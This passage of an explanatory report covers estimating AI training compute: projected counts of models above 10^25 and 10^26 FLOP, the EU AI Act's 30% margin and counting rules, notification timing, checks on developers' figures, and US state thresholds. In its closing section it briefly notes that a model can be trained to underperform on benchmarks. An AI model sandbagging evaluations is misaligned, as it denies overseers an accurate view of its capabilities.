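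Next, Kumar and Manning divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In past data, models up to a tenth the size of a year's largest model used about a tenth of that year's training compute, models up to a hundredth of its size used about a hundredth, and so on. They vary this relationship slightly and let the largest model take between 5% and 50% of the total. Their program fills each size range with models until the models account for all of that range's compute. They run it 1,000 times and report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

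This pattern implies that each factor of ten in compute below the year's largest model contains roughly the same number of notable models. Noise in the estimates would therefore move about as many of a single year's models above a threshold as below it when the threshold is well below the frontier, and the inflation correction wouldn't apply. The even spread arises partly because the database leaves out many small models.

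Epoch AI projects the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money invested in hardware, the computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then takes the historical distribution of training compute relative to the largest run, adjusts it for the expected number of models near the frontier, and samples as many models from it as developers are expected to release.

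Epoch AI varies three inputs between its scenarios: investment, the total number of notable models, and the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In the conservative scenario, investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and three models a year are near the frontier. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030, and more than 50 models a year are near the frontier. Epoch AI describes these scenarios as plausible extremes, so the range between them isn't a 90% interval.

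Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to predict the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Including their intervals, the predictions range from 25 to 2,007 models across the three dates and the two curves they drew, which is too wide a range for a regulator to plan its staffing around.

| Projection | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
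| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2025 | 32 | 45 | 64 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2026 | 51 | 77 | 119 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2026 | 12 | 24 | 38 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
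| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 | – | 2,007 |

The first two studies nearly agree on how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP around the start of 2027, with medians of 24 and 30. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies extrapolate from the same database. Their longer projections are further apart. Epoch AI's median reaches 80 models in 2028, while Kumar and Manning's reaches 81 by the end of that year and assumes a smaller share of compute goes into training.

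Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models above a threshold to stay stable from year to year if the threshold moves with the frontier. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35 across the four years.

### What the projected ranges leave out

Neither of the first two projections allows for errors in the compute estimates behind it. Kumar and Manning's intervals cover the growth rate, the largest model's share of compute and the division among model sizes, but they state that the intervals exclude the effect of missing models. Epoch AI gives each scenario an 80% interval for the price of computing speed, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute. The interval for price includes uncertainty about number format and utilisation in future runs, but Epoch AI still treats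 the past estimates as exact. Erben and colleagues present their wide intervals as the uncertainty of the prediction and don't allow separately for errors in the estimates.

If the past estimates share an error with an uncertainty factor of 2, and the count follows the square-root rule, the count is uncertain by roughly a further factor of 1.4. Including this factor widens Kumar and Manning's interval for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 from 51–119 to about 45–135. The change is modest because uncertainty about growth already makes the interval wide.

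Both projections have been tested on past data. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals contained all 12 of the yearly counts they checked for fixed thresholds from 2020 to 2023. But four of those counts were zeros that the model predicted with no spread, and the data used to fit the model included those years. The test therefore shows that the model can reproduce data it was fitted to, which is a weaker result than predicting data it hasn't seen.

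Epoch AI tested its forecasts by predicting the number of new models in 2024 using only data up to an earlier cutoff year. Across four thresholds, the predictions were off by an average of five models when the cutoff was two years earlier and 8.5 when it was five years earlier. These tests extended the trend in training compute directly, so they didn't check the part of the forecasting model that derives compute from investment. Using the distribution of compute from 2010 instead of 2017 can also change the predicted counts by up to a factor of 2.

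### Projections and actual counts

The early evidence fits Kumar and Manning's projection for models above 10^25 FLOP. Their median for the end of 2024 was 23, and Epoch AI had counted 24. Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI count of about 30 for April 2025. Epoch AI's list reached 33 around the middle of that year, roughly halfway between Kumar and Manning's end-of-2024 median and their median of 45 for the end of 2025. By then the count had already passed 25, the low end of the range by Erben and colleagues.

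Without a newer itemised list, nobody can say whether the number of models above 10^25 FLOP is now near 77. If it is, the list of 33 is missing more than half of them, and its age matters more for a current count than all the errors in its estimates.

Three models, the two on the list and Grok 4, have published central estimates above 10^26. That is fewer than the roughly ten that Epoch AI projected by the start of 2026, and at the bottom of the range of 3 to 11 that Kumar and Manning projected by the end of 2025. GPT-4.5 would be a fourth if the hardware-time figure derived earlier is right. The count is a minimum because it includes only models whose estimates appear in these sources.

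The largest known training run has hardly grown either. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest, at only about 1.1 times its estimate for Grok-3, which was released in February 2025. At 4.6 times a year, the largest run would have grown about elevenfold over that period. Either developers have carried out larger runs that outsiders can't estimate, or runs have grown more slowly than the projection assumed.

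Secrecy makes it hard to tell these explanations apart. Both projections extrapolate the number of notable models with a compute estimate. If developers disclose less, fewer new models get an estimate, and the recorded count falls behind the projection even if as many large models exist as projected. A fair test of a projection would have to include models without a compute estimate in the 2026 count and assign each a probability of being above the threshold.

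## Deciding whether one model is above a legal threshold

Errors that partly cancel in a count don't cancel in a decision about a single model, which can impose legal duties on a company.

The answer also depends on who makes the estimate. A developer has records of its chips, hours and tokens, so it can often estimate its training compute to within a few tens of per cent. An outsider who has to guess some of those inputs can rarely get closer than a factor of 2 or 3. The EU therefore makes developers estimate their own compute. Outside estimates are more useful for deciding which developers to question.

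### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", including evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against cyberattacks. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

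The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. Rounding can make a model that is above the threshold appear to be exactly at it, where the presumption does not apply. For example, an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25. The provider should therefore keep the unrounded figure in its records.

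A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that the model is an exception and doesn't present systemic risks, usually by showing that its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. Safety measures aren't grounds for an exemption, and the extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

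The Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level of capability, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better case that the model lacks high-impact capabilities now than it would have had in 2023, because training used about a fortieth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

A model below the threshold can still come under the extra duties, because the Commission can designate it as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but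 didn't. In that case the duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

Designation below the threshold may stay rare for now. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported on an internal document in which the Commission had given low priority to rules on the criteria for designating models, which leaves compute as the main practical test.

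### The 30% margin

The annex to the guidelines lets providers use any estimation method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The annex describes a hardware-based method and an architecture-based method, which correspond to the hardware-time and parameter-token estimates used so far. Operations count equally in every number format, including 8-bit.

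A 30% margin is hard to meet without the developer's records. In one of the annex's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If utilisation was actually 30%, the low end of the typical range, the true figure is 4.0 × 10^23, which is 39% lower and outside the margin. Assuming 39% utilisation would keep both ends of the typical range within the margin, but only if the chip-hour count was almost exact. A provider can avoid the problem by measuring its utilisation.

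If a provider reports R and meets the accuracy requirement, the true value lies between 0.7R and 1.3R:

| Reported compute (FLOP) | Range the margin allows (FLOP) | Could the model be on the other side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × 10^25 | 0.49 to 0.91 × 10^25 | No |
| 0.8 × 10^25 | 0.56 to 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 to 1.95 × 10^25 | No |

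The margin leaves the answer open for any reported figure between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25.

The guidelines only partly settle what happens to the model at 0.8 × 10^25. They base the duty to notify on the "estimated value", so an honest estimate of 0.8 × 10^25 doesn't trigger it. The provider must instead monitor its compute closely and notify if the total reaches the threshold. But the Act's presumption depends on the actual amount of computation, and the guidelines don't raise the threshold by 30%. If better records later show 1.04 × 10^25, the provider knows the model is above the threshold and has two weeks to notify.

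The most natural reading is that the estimate determines when the provider has to notify, while the true amount determines whether the presumption applies. On that reading, the margin sets a standard of accuracy and doesn't create an exemption. The text doesn't cover cases where nobody can establish the true amount more precisely. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* acknowledges that it isn't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

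The guidelines also don't specify how often an estimate must be within 30%. If the margin works like a 90% interval, a model reported at 0.8 × 10^25 has about an 8% chance of being above the threshold, and one reported at 0.95 × 10^25 has about a 37% chance.

A provider's choice of method can also affect whether its model exceeds the 10^25 threshold. Suppose the parameter-token method gives 0.8 × 10^25 and the hardware-time method gives 1.3 × 10^25. Both figures could be within 30% of the true value, for example if it is 1.0 × 10^25, and the guidelines let the provider report either. Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both and would compare their geometric mean with the threshold. In this example it is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. However, the annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the two estimates differ. It gives 0.99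 × 10^25, just below the threshold, so the outcome would depend on which mean is used.

### What counts as training compute

Differences in what computation is counted can matter more than the 30% margin. The European Commission counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Erben and colleagues count computation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training signals that depend on that model's current state.

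| Compute used for | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Count | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | May leave out | Leave out |
| Training several models that the developer combines into a mixture of experts | Count all of them | Count only the largest |
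| Training a larger "teacher" model | May leave out | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | May leave out | Leave out |

Synthetic data is text or other training material that a model generates. The Commission includes discarded samples because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts all 100.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens. Two trillion of those tokens are synthetic. An earlier model of the same size generated them, and the developer kept one sample in ten, so the earlier model generated 20 trillion tokens in all. Training costs 6 FLOP per parameter and token, and generating text costs 2:

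training = 6 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^13 = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

generation = 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The total under the guidelines is 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider has to notify the Commission. Under the rule proposed by Erben and colleagues, the total is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the provider doesn't have to notify. The total under the guidelines exceeds the threshold only because it includes the samples the developer discarded. Counting only the samples the developer kept would give 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model exceeds the threshold under the guidelines if the developer keeps fewer than one sample in four.

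The Commission's position follows the Act more closely, because recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but give practical reasons for leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data. An auditor can't easily tell which text in a dataset is synthetic or which model wrote it. The compute behind a sample can also vary widely, depending on how many others the developer rejected. UltraFeedback, a dataset for training models on preferences, used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. A developer that buys private synthetic data may have no way of knowing how much compute the seller used.

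The Commission's rule also has the odd side effect that the developer in the example could lower its total to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model. If it made its synthetic data public, the compute used to generate that data would no longer have to count.

The rules for combined models can produce an even larger difference. If a developer combines four models, each trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, into a mixture of experts, its compute under the guidelines is at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would start from 3 × 10^24, because they think that combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could exploit their rule to hide compute.

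Most outside estimates leave out synthetic data generation, so they tend to be too low for a decision under EU law. An outsider who knows that a developer generated a lot of synthetic data should add compute for it to the central estimate, as with post-training.

### When the duty to notify begins

A provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts. The guidelines call for an estimate of total training compute before pretraining begins, because developers of large models plan their runs and reserve chips in advance. If that estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify. A provider may also have to notify before training ends if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. The guidelines don't define this as a probability. An 8% chance would hardly qualify, but it is less clear whether a 37% chance would.

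According to Erben and colleagues, three to twelve months before training, a developer has only a design concept, an approximate parameter count and a limit on the available compute. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before training make its estimate of training compute more reliable. Once the developer commits its chips and fixes the configuration, it can estimate the total with high confidence. Erben and colleagues consider this the best time to notify. Their detailed timeline puts this time between a few days and two weeks before training, but a recommendation in their summary puts it at three to four weeks.

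If the first estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep checking. For example, it might plan a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then decide halfway through to train on 20% more data. The expected total rises to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two weeks start when the provider learns this, even if the run has used less than half of that amount.

A model can also cross the threshold after release. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle. If a model is released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider later uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for further reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider's estimate that was correct at release can therefore become out of date.

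Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Many of the models on Epoch AI's list are in this group, so a model's absence from an official list before then would be weak evidence about its compute.

### Checking a developer's figure

A regulator can compare a provider's hardware-time estimate with its parameter-token estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of 10 as evidence that the provider hasn't complied. The Commission can ask for the inputs to both estimates, even though the guidelines require only one estimate.

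A cut-off of a factor of 10 between the estimates is suitable for accusing someone but much too loose for finding errors. If both estimates are accurate to within about 30% and their errors are independent, they should differ by more than a factor of 1.8 only about once in a hundred cases. Larger gaps can have innocent causes, such as a difference in scope, so a regulator could ask the developer to explain any gap of a factor of 2 or more, and suspect wrongdoing only if the developer can't explain it.

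The check also can't detect a developer that falsifies both figures consistently. If a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP but reports only a quarter of its token count and chip-hours, both methods give 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing reported figures can't rule out fraud. Direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

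Other evidence can make a lie harder to sustain:

- **Energy use.** A regulator can infer chip-hours from the energy a training run consumed. But the Act lets providers report an estimate of their energy use, and that figure comes from the same company.
- **Cloud records.** Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the training run. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, though, and a developer can split its work between several companies or use its own chips.
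- **Benchmark scores.** A model that performs unusually well for its reported compute deserves a closer look. It may simply be efficient, and estimates from benchmark scores are too imprecise to settle a case near the line.
- **Whistleblowers.** An employee can reveal a false token count that no calculation would expose. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, now has a reporting tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

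Undeclared training runs are even harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large computing clusters, and mention a US executive order that required companies to report any cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP per second. At 39% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^25 FLOP in three days and 10^26 in a month. Owning one shows that a company could have trained a model above the threshold, but is weak evidence that the company did so.

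### Enforcement so far

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks and, as a last resort, withdraw a model from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A provider can therefore be fined for a careless compute figure even if the model is below the threshold.

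The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the office. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 but did not delay enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models.

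The Commission doesn't seem to have published a list of models with systemic risk yet, and there doesn't seem to have been a public designation or dispute that depended on a compute estimate. When a list does appear, it may not include compute figures, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets when it publishes the list (myctrl.tools, *Article 52.6*).

### The 10^26 rules in California and New York

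California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The law also covers developers that have started training a model and intend to use that much compute, so it can apply before the final total is known. Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

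New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required the compute to cost more than $100 million. At the earlier price of $2.12 per H100-hour and 39% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $150 million with 16-bit numbers but only about $76 million with 8-bit numbers, so the number format could have decided whether that version covered a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

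Neither state allows an error margin or prescribes an estimation method. A developer that estimates 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, accurate to within 30%, can't tell from its estimate whether it is above the 10^26 threshold. The usual standard in US civil cases is whether something is more likely than not, which for a compute estimate means whether the median is above 10^26 FLOP.

California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer could argue that generating data isn't part of a training run, while a regulator could argue that it is if the model learns from its own outputs during reinforcement learning. For a model close to the threshold, whether this compute counts could matter more than the accuracy of the estimate.

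### Choosing a decision rule

An outsider usually can't wait for perfect information, so they need a rule for deciding when to act. The invented model from the section on combining estimates is a useful test case. Its combined estimate is 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP if the two methods' errors are independent and 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP if their correlation is 0.5. In both cases, the probability that the model exceeds the EU's threshold is above 99%. The probability that it exceeds 10^26 FLOP is 17% with independent errors and 28% with correlated ones.

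| Rule for treating the model as above 10^26 | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate is above 10^26 | No | No |
| Probability is above 50% | No | No |
| Probability is above 25% | No | Yes |
| Probability is above 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Central estimate is above 5 × 10^25, a buffer of a factor of 2 | Yes | Yes |

Classifying a model as above the threshold when its central estimate is above it is the same as requiring a probability of more than 50%, if the central estimate is the median. This rule is simple and suits a database that has to list each model as either above or below the threshold. It gives equal weight to false alarms and misses, and the result doesn't depend on how uncertain the estimate is.

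A probability cut-off can reflect the costs of both errors. Let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If p is the probability that the model is above the threshold, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when:

p > A ÷ (A + M)

The cut-off is 25% if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. For the invented model, acting makes sense if a miss is at least 4.9 times as bad as a false alarm when the errors are independent, or at least 2.6 times as bad when they are correlated.

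The drawback is that the decision can depend on an input nobody knows well. With a cut-off of 25%, it depends on the guessed correlation between errors. It is better to calculate the probability under several plausible assumptions, including assumptions about which compute the law counts, and see whether the decision changes. If generating synthetic data added 20% to the invented model's compute and the law counted it, the probability with independent errors would rise from 17% to 27%.

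A buffer is easier to apply because it needs only the central estimate, and it works well when all the estimates are about equally precise. For example, a provider that follows the 30% standard could treat any estimate above 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP as possibly above the EU threshold. For outside estimates, a fixed buffer can give priority to the wrong models. With a buffer of a factor of 2, a model estimated at 6 × 10^25 FLOP counts as possibly above a 10^26 threshold, even if its estimate is accurate within a factor of 1.1 and it therefore has practically no chance of being above it. A model estimated at 4 × 10^25 FLOP with an uncertainty factor of 10 doesn't count, although it has a 26% chance of being above the threshold.

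The right probability cut-off depends on what action it triggers. Asking a developer for its chip-hours takes little effort and may remove most of the uncertainty, so a regulator can reasonably ask when the probability that a model is above the threshold is only 5% or 10%. If it asked about 100 models like the invented one, with independent errors, it would expect about 83 of the requests to be unnecessary, but it would also find the roughly 17 models above the threshold that it would miss by not asking.

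A fine or a public accusation needs much stronger evidence, because a false alarm could seriously damage a company. An outside estimate with an uncertainty factor of 3 is rarely enough. The central estimate would have to be at least 3 × 10^26 for the regulator to be 95% sure that the model is above 10^26. The regulator should get the developer's records before deciding, and base the decision on those.

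A provider that notifies unnecessarily may face extra work and attention from regulators, while one that fails to notify risks a fine and duties that date back to when the model crossed the threshold. If the provider's estimate is just below the threshold, the easiest first step is usually to improve the estimate. If that doesn't settle the question, contacting the AI Office early is safer than relying on the 30% margin.

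### The case against using compute at all

Some critics think the test itself is flawed. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and capabilities is becoming less predictable, that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 have no clear scientific justification. If compute is a poor guide to risk, estimating it more precisely won't make it a better one.

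Good evidence supports this objection. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that added only about 2% to its training compute. They also warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them mainly through post-training that used little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign that developers were doing this.

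Even a major model can fall below a high threshold. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model when it came out, but by the earlier illustrative estimate, its training compute was above the EU's threshold and probably below 10^26.

The main argument for using compute as a first test is that the alternatives have worse problems. Benchmarks measure capabilities more directly, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and a developer can train a model to underperform on them. A threshold based on cost would allow more compute each year as computing gets cheaper. At the rate of 1.35 times a year that Erben and colleagues cite, a fixed sum would buy about 2.5 times as much compute after three years. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and outsiders can partly check the estimate without seeing the model.

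This reply is convincing if compute only determines whom the regulator examines first. The AI Act comes close to that, because a provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a capable model trained with compute below the threshold, though this helps only if the Commission does so. California's law has no similar provision for capable models trained with less than 10^26 operations, so the objection is stronger there.
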